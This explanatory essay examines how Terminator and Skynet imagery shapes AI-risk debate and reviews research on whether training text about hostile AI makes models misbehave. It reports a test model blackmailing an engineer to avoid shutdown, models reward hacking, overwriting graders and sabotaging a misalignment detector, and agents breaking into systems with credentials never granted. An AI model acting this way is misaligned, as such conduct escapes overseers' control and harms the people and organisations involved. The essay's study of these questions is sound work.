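On NPR, the presenter Scott Detrow saw the films as a straightforward warning that an AI with too much power will seize control and kill people. He could hardly believe that Cameron's action films felt relevant to real life, but he did not think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos. Brumfiel also doubted that the world was heading for a *Terminator* scenario "just yet".

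Other writers have connected the film more directly with researchers' warnings. An article on topontiki.gr retold the plot of *Terminator 2*, then reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. It also quoted Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, who believed AI could kill everyone. The writer made clear that neither man had claimed Skynet had been built. Even so, readers may well remember the film plot and the personal estimate as a single claim, although the plot doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

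Some people go further and treat the films as evidence. In *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses*, an article for The Independent's Spanish edition, Bruce Golding quotes an X user who called *Terminator* a documentary series. The user argued that anything a person can imagine can happen and sooner or later will, but that argument applies equally to the friendly robots in other films.

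### Skynet as a reason not to worry

The same films help sceptics, who can reject the plot without discussing the argument. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay by Yann LeCun and Tony Zador, takes its title from the films but offers serious reasoning about self-preservation, the part of the plot that best matches the technical argument.

In September 2026, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Golding that AI as currently designed could not produce killer robots like those in the films, because the models react to instructions, have no ideas of their own and are not plotting to kill anybody. This is a reasonable reply to someone who expects Skynet, but it does not answer Russell or Omohundro, who argue that a system could resist people while doing what it was told.

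Misra also said that models can't cause physical harm without access, permission and authority, which nobody has to give them. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on flaws in OpenAI's security and said the models had done what people asked. But the agents went beyond their task and used login credentials that OpenAI had never given them, so withholding permission helps only if a system can't get access without it.

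His argument about self-improvement is better. He said that a model can propose an idea and check it quickly if everything happens inside a computer, but that knowledge of the physical world requires experiments. The need for experiments would slow an AI's progress in medicine or materials more than in AI research, most of which takes place inside computers.

Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University told Golding that people could avoid a Skynet by not giving AI control of things that could hurt them. He thought the chance of AI killing humanity was very low because people are not that naive when they design software. But he had also heard of a shopping program that spent far too much of its users' money because its developers forgot to set a limit. The harm was small, but the example fits poorly with his trust in designers to be careful.

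A person can reject the films and still want AI to be safer. *Skynet, Colossus, and the Problem With Science-Fiction Apocalypses*, published in October 2026 by the personal news blog WPS News, contrasts the two fictional computers with physical limits and human decisions. It also calls for reliable safeguards and independent testing, and argues that companies' promises are not enough.

### The "Terminator conundrum"

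Military officials and campaigners use the films to discuss a different problem, weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In 2016 Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum". He meant that machines might be able to make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the law.

Cameron has spoken about both this problem and the broader one. In a 2023 television interview he called the weaponisation of AI "the biggest danger" and worried that nobody could de-escalate a war between such systems. In a 2024 video he said "the Skynet problem" was "an actual thing".

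The AP article also describes Lavender, a program that Israel has used to help find targets in Gaza. According to an intelligence officer who used it, Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. A Reddit user joked that Skynet had arrived with a pleasant name. The Israeli military says that people still make the decisions, because its analysts examine each target independently with senior officers. The important question is how independent an analyst's judgment can be once the software has given someone a high score. The same question applies to the judge in Conitzer's bail example.

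None of this depends on self-improvement or resistance to shutdown. A weapon could follow its programming exactly, stop when told to, and still kill the wrong people because its designers chose bad criteria for selecting targets. Someone could therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons without fearing an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. Supporters of a ban and people who fear an explosion use the same image from a film, which can make them seem to agree more than they do.

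### Why the Terminator became the standard image

In December 2018 the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* summarized the conclusions of four workshops on fictional and factual stories about AI. More than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and artists took part. They found that English-language stories tend to give AI a human body and to predict either paradise or disaster.

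They suggested several practical reasons for this. Film and television need bodies for the audience to look at, and conflict makes a better plot than a world where nothing goes wrong. Studios prefer to pay for films that resemble earlier successes, and newspapers working quickly reuse familiar pictures. British newspapers usually illustrated articles on AI safety with the Terminator. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the work, contrasts this with Japan, where AI more often appears as a friend or a tool, like the cartoon robot cat Doraemon.

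The workshops gathered informed opinion but did not measure how stories affect people. Participants feared that misleading stories could lead to bad regulation, wasted research money and neglect of present problems such as biased software. They also asked for large surveys and studies of the media, because little such evidence existed.

Some earlier evidence suggested that fiction and public opinion share a theme. Researchers had searched more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or its loss, came up repeatedly in films about AI. Members of the public raised the same subject in discussions the Royal Society organised. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted ideas from 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four hopes, each paired with a fear. One pair matches the hope that AI will bring power over others with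 the fear that it will turn on its owners. They thought control separated the hope from the fear in every pair. But a shared theme doesn't show that films cause the fear, since screenwriters may choose the subject because people already worry about it.

### What a British survey found

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal measured how widely people in Britain held these hopes and fears. They surveyed 1,078 adults from an online panel and weighted the answers to represent the population. About 15% had not heard of AI or were unsure, and answered no further questions. The others read eight statements about what AI might do, including these four. Here "concerned" and "excited" mean answers at either end of a ten-point scale, and "likely" means a score of 8 or more.

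| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |

The fear closest to Skynet was common, but people worried slightly more about being replaced. They also thought AI weapons were more likely than computers more powerful than people. Unlike the films, the statement about powerful computers includes no awakening, attack or attempt to switch anything off, so someone can agree with it without expecting Judgment Day.

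Before showing people these statements, Cave and colleagues asked them how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction and two named *The Terminator*. This is weak evidence against the influence of films, because the researchers didn't ask where the answers came from. Someone can get an idea of AI from a film without thinking of the film when describing AI.

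Differences between groups are also hard to interpret. Men were more likely than women to have heard that computers might become more powerful than people (48% against 39%). Cave and colleagues suggest this may be because science fiction was long aimed at boys. But men may also read more technology news. People with higher incomes and more education were more aware of the idea than others (47% against 39%). This surprised the researchers, because tabloid newspapers often print pictures of the Terminator beside harmless AI stories. If the idea had spread mainly through those pictures, one might have expected the opposite result.

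### Whether fiction changes opinions

Several surveys have found that how much science fiction people watch predicts their attitudes to AI or robots, but this correlation doesn't show that the films shape those attitudes. People who already distrust technology may enjoy films that confirm their suspicions, and people who love technology may also watch a lot of science fiction. It is also hard to find a comparison group that hasn't seen the films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. That minority probably differs from everyone else in other ways, such as age.

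The same study cites a survey in which 58% of people said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but the survey combined these in one answer, so it is impossible to tell how much came from fiction. The study also cites an analysis of the New York Times that found more optimism than pessimism about AI over the years, so frightening pictures in some newspapers do not mean that the press as a whole was alarmist.

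The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter designed a survey experiment on fiction and the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. Such experiments measure an effect by assigning people at random to different material and comparing their answers. As Young and Carpenter explain on the politics site Good Authority, scholars had claimed that popular culture makes certain political arguments easier to make, but had hardly tested this.

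In separate work, Carpenter looked at whether the phrase "killer robots" frightens people into supporting a ban. Support was much the same whether the question mentioned the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that campaigners were drawing on a fear people already had, although the phrase seemed to affect press coverage. This is good evidence about the label but much weaker evidence about the influence of films, because anyone who has seen *The Terminator* may think of it when reading about autonomous weapons under either name. For a later study, *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events, since research on popular culture and policy had rarely looked at how campaigns work in practice.

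*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), a paper on dystopian stories, reports three experiments in which such stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it. The experiments were not about AI, so applying them to Skynet is a guess. But the heroes of *Terminator 2* break into Cyberdyne and destroy its research. A film like that might change what people consider justified against an AI company more than it changes how likely they think a machine uprising is.

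In the Qubit article *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni* (autumn 2026), researchers describe interviews with 60 Hungarian university students, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25. The students described bad futures easily and in detail, and many brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror* without prompting. Even those who had not seen the films knew the basic stories from jokes and conversations. Most did not expect the plots to come true, but used them to think through what might go wrong. Interviews with 60 students can't show how common this is in the wider population.

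### Whether the comparison helps

Skynet makes it easy to grasp the difficult idea that a machine might resist being switched off. Explaining instrumental convergence takes several steps, but most people who have seen *Terminator 2* already know that Skynet's operators tried to shut it down too late. The comparison can also start a discussion with people whom a technical term would put off. The Royal Society's participants thought that stories could help people debate possible futures, and that researchers could use a familiar film to begin explaining how AI really works.

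The Skynet image may lead people to look for the wrong signs. Someone waiting for a machine to become conscious has little reason to worry about an unconscious agent that steals login credentials, or about staff who approve code they have not read. Someone who expects a machine to hate people may find a polite chatbot reassuring. Picturing the threat as an armed robot also makes the absence of robots seem safe, although OpenAI's agents needed only network access to do damage.

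The Royal Society also feared that imaginary dangers would distract people from real ones. The case for that concern is weaker now than in 2018. The participants thought that the technology in many popular stories was decades or even centuries away, if it was possible at all, but by 2026 AI agents had broken into several real organisations. Hoes and Gilardi also found no sign of this distraction among the readers in their experiments.

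A more lasting problem may be that people can describe few good futures. The Hungarian students described their hopes briefly and in general terms, such as better health care or automated housework, and seldom mentioned changes in who owns or controls AI. By the second round of interviews, many had used ChatGPT, and this had begun to influence their ideas alongside films. It made AI seem less remote, but most still pictured a good future as a more convenient version of the present.

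## Whether stories about hostile AI change how models behave

Developers train language models on much of the text on the internet, including plot summaries of the *Terminator* films, jokes about Skynet and essays on how an AI might deceive its makers. If most passages about engineers trying to shut down an AI describe the AI resisting, a model learns to predict resistance. When developers later instruct the model to answer as an AI assistant, it may respond the way AIs in its training text usually do.

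In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the idea that a model might misbehave because AIs in its training text do. He was writing as TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Unlike the cause Omohundro described, this one would lead a model to resist shutdown whether or not resistance served any goal. Turner has since told Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

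### Documents that describe cheating

In the 2025 Anthropic study *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a narrow version of the idea. They had a model write two sets of documents about Claude. One set, of 150 million tokens, described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other, of 92 million tokens, said that Claude never did it. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it.

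The researchers trained models on one set or the other and gave them tasks that invited cheating. One task asked for a glowing review of a phone, and the model failed if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported faults.

| Model | Before | After documents saying Claude cheats | After documents saying it never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, an experimental model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
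| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Descriptions of cheating alone therefore changed how often these models cheated. One experimental model, however, did not cheat more after reading that Claude cheats, and the researchers don't know why. The documents were also much more direct than a film about Skynet, because they made claims about Claude by name.

Ordinary assistant training afterwards removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the test that graded a program, and left only slight increases in milder cheating. But another experiment suggests that some of the influence remained without showing. The researchers took models that showed very little reward-seeking after assistant training and trained them further on a toy task that rewarded cheating. All of them got worse, and those previously trained on text saying that Claude cheats got much worse than the others.

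### Four models trained from scratch

Hu and colleagues used their documents to further train models that had already learned from ordinary text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch so they could control everything the models learned about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

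One model got this text unchanged. For another, the researchers removed nearly all discussion of AI, using a filter that flagged about 9% of the web documents. The other two got the unchanged text with about 1% invented documents added. AIs behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other. The invented documents imitated news stories, research papers, science fiction and film summaries.

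The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, based on *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like 2,671 of those in the test. The researchers based the other 1,503 on a textbook and wrote no matching documents.

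| Training text | Misaligned answers, matched questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results are much better evidence that good examples help than that hostile stories do harm. Training on billions of tokens about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned answers by six points on the matched questions and not at all on the others. Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned answers, but the filter took out friendly and neutral text as well as hostile text, so the reduction can't be attributed to hostile stories alone. A model choosing at random would give misaligned answers half the time, so the model trained on unchanged text may have learned little about how an AI should act.

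Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on unchanged text still gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given extra examples of good behaviour. Surprisingly, the model given extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on unchanged text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

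The *Alignment Pretraining* draft of December 2025 had reported the opposite. Without the instruction, the model that had seen bad examples gave 60% misaligned answers, compared with 46% for the model that hadn't. The researchers added the bad examples only near the end of initial training for the draft, but throughout it for the later version. This difference in timing may explain the reversal, since the later paper also found that some ways of adding such text left a model worse after assistant training. But the researchers could not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance, because each model takes about 20,000 hours of processor time to train.

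Readers of the draft suspected that the good examples worked because they closely resembled the test. The final version had about 2,800 of them for each matched question. The large improvement on the textbook questions partly answers this objection, though the same AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same format. A multiple-choice test also measures only what a model says an AI would do, and an agent with tools might act differently. The assistant training did not include the trial-and-error training on reasoning tasks that leading companies now use.

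*Alignment Pretraining* found that the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found that the first stage of training has uneven effects. Using an artificial world, it varied the share of misaligned examples in the first stage of a small model's training. A larger share made bad behaviour spread more widely if the model had learned it on a hard task, but made little difference if the task was easy.

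### What Anthropic said about blackmail

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional test scenario, often resorted to blackmail, threatening to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*). A year later, the company wrote on X that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

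The research behind that statement is more tentative. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Claude's safety training had mistakenly encouraged blackmail, whether the behaviour had spread from other training, or whether the safety training had left a gap. They favour the last explanation. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so when tested as an agent, the model relied on what it had learned from text. They think it "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

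Two findings support them. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test about sabotaging research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it drew less on its safety training. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail. A larger set of stories, together with documents explaining Anthropic's principles for Claude, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

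This shows that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model without science fiction to see whether it still blackmailed anyone. They also cut misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1% without using stories, by training on three million tokens of conversations in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas.

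Their case against the other explanations also has a gap. They argue that misbehaviour kept falling during further trial-and-error training, but that training used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it could not show whether rewards for programming or other work had contributed to the misbehaviour. Tice's group complains in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that Anthropic did not describe its work in enough detail for others to replicate it.

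### Rewards, instructions and role-play

Training rewards can produce similar behavior without the influence of stories about hostile AI. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned in other ways. One deliberately built a weak tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. When the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

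The models learned to cheat because they were rewarded for it, but the rewards don't explain why one sentence permitting it made such a difference. According to the researchers, the models had learned from text that cheating goes with other bad behaviour, and permission to cheat broke the association. If so, text and rewards both contributed to the models' behaviour, though the text need not have been about evil machines.

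The instructions in a test can also produce the behaviour. In one version of the blackmail test, the model reasoned that decommissioning would end its ability to serve "American interests", the goal it had been given. Russell's coffee-fetching robot would reach the same conclusion without having read any stories about AI. The test's designers also wanted a striking result. Willison quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was meant to produce "something to describe to policymakers".

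Finally, the model may treat a contrived scene as a story and write the next dramatic step. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened. But human characters in fiction often blackmail each other, so a model could have learned the plot from novels without AI. Role-play explains the Hugging Face attack less well, because those agents broke into real systems and mostly reasoned about how the test would score them.

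| Explanation | Change that should reduce the behaviour | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Text about hostile AI | Remove only that text and keep all other training the same | Tice and colleagues removed nearly all text about AI, and misaligned answers fell |
| Rewards in training | Stop rewarding cheating, or tell the model it is allowed | Permission cut wider misalignment by 75% to 90% |
| Instructions in the test | Take away the assigned goal but keep the threat of shutdown | The model gave the assigned goal as its reason |
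| Role-play | Make the situation realistic and undramatic | Agents also attacked real systems in July 2026 |

Because these causes can combine, the most useful experiment would train four models, with or without text about hostile AI and with or without rewards for cheating. Suppose the models misbehaved 2% of the time with neither, 4% with the text alone and 10% with the rewards alone. If the two effects simply added up, a model with both would misbehave about 12% of the time. If it misbehaved 30% of the time instead, the text would have made the rewards more dangerous, as Hu and colleagues' results on a toy task suggest. If capable agents working on realistic tasks misbehaved equally often with and without the text, whether or not they were rewarded for cheating, that would be strong evidence against Turner's hypothesis.

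### Filtering, adding and marking text

Developers could filter hostile portrayals out of the training text, but Tice and colleagues found that this helped much less than adding examples of AI behaving well. A model that knew nothing about how AI can go wrong would also be little use for alignment research or for advising governments on the subject. One commenter on the draft added that such a model would probably learn to cheat eventually, and would then be less able to recognise and correct the fault.

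Others object that a very capable AI would rediscover deception by itself. In the discussion of *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Turner replied that he only wanted to avoid training models on the claim that AIs deceive, not to keep them ignorant of deception. His reply answers the objection for a model that imitates the AIs it has read about, but not for one that works out that deception would help it reach a goal.

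Adding good examples takes fewer resources. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from 500 million tokens of invented text in the last 1% of the initial training, and average scores on tests of ability fell by only two to four points. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* mentions a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook for about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well. Long stories may be inefficient, however. When Tice's group tried stories from Silverbook's team, the stories helped less than the short invented documents, perhaps because little of a novel's text is about how the AI should behave.

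A third proposal is to mark the text, so that a model can learn about hostile AI without applying the lesson to itself. Young describes an experiment in which a 120-billion-parameter model learned from documents saying that AIs misbehave only in a special mode with its own symbol. He reports that misalignment then spread selectively. However, anything that triggers the special mode might bring out all the bad behaviour at once. Labelling stories as fiction may not be enough, because the stories that improved Claude's behaviour were clearly fictional, and it is hard to see why the label would stop only the bad ones from having an effect.

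It is unclear whether the problem will grow. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's concern that it may become far worse once models consider themselves superhuman, because text about superhuman AI is much more negative than text about ordinary chatbots. A successor might then start with worse expectations than its builder did. The *AI 2027* team expects text to have less influence over time, because companies are devoting more of their computing power to later training. Results from OpenAI give this some support. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues found that rewarding good traits in realistic situations improved behaviour well beyond the situations used in training. Stronger later training is reassuring, however, only if it rewards the right traits.

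### Whether writers should keep quiet

If text about dangerous AI makes AI more dangerous, people who warn about the danger might be increasing it. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on Hu and colleagues' study to advise against publishing threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic, but otherwise supports open discussion.

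Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, worried that others would go further and use the idea to dismiss anyone who warned about AI. He asked Turner to say plainly that people should keep discussing how AI might be misaligned. Turner found this too defensive and pointed out that whether such writing does harm is an empirical question. He then added a notice to his post saying that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would have too little effect to matter among trillions of other tokens.

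The numbers support his view. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, or roughly one part in 77 million of a ten-trillion-token collection. The invented documents that Tice and colleagues gave each model would fill about 42,000 such novels, yet the documents about hostile AI had only a small effect. The 14 million tokens of stories that helped Claude equal about a hundred novels, but Anthropic concentrated them in a separate stage of training, which no outside writer can do.

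Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, makes a similar case in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Its members have an interest in the answer because they wrote one of the best-known stories of AI takeover. But their main practical point doesn't depend on how large the effect is. A few companies choose what goes into training, and they can remove, outweigh or label a story far more easily than anyone could persuade the whole world to stop writing about the danger.
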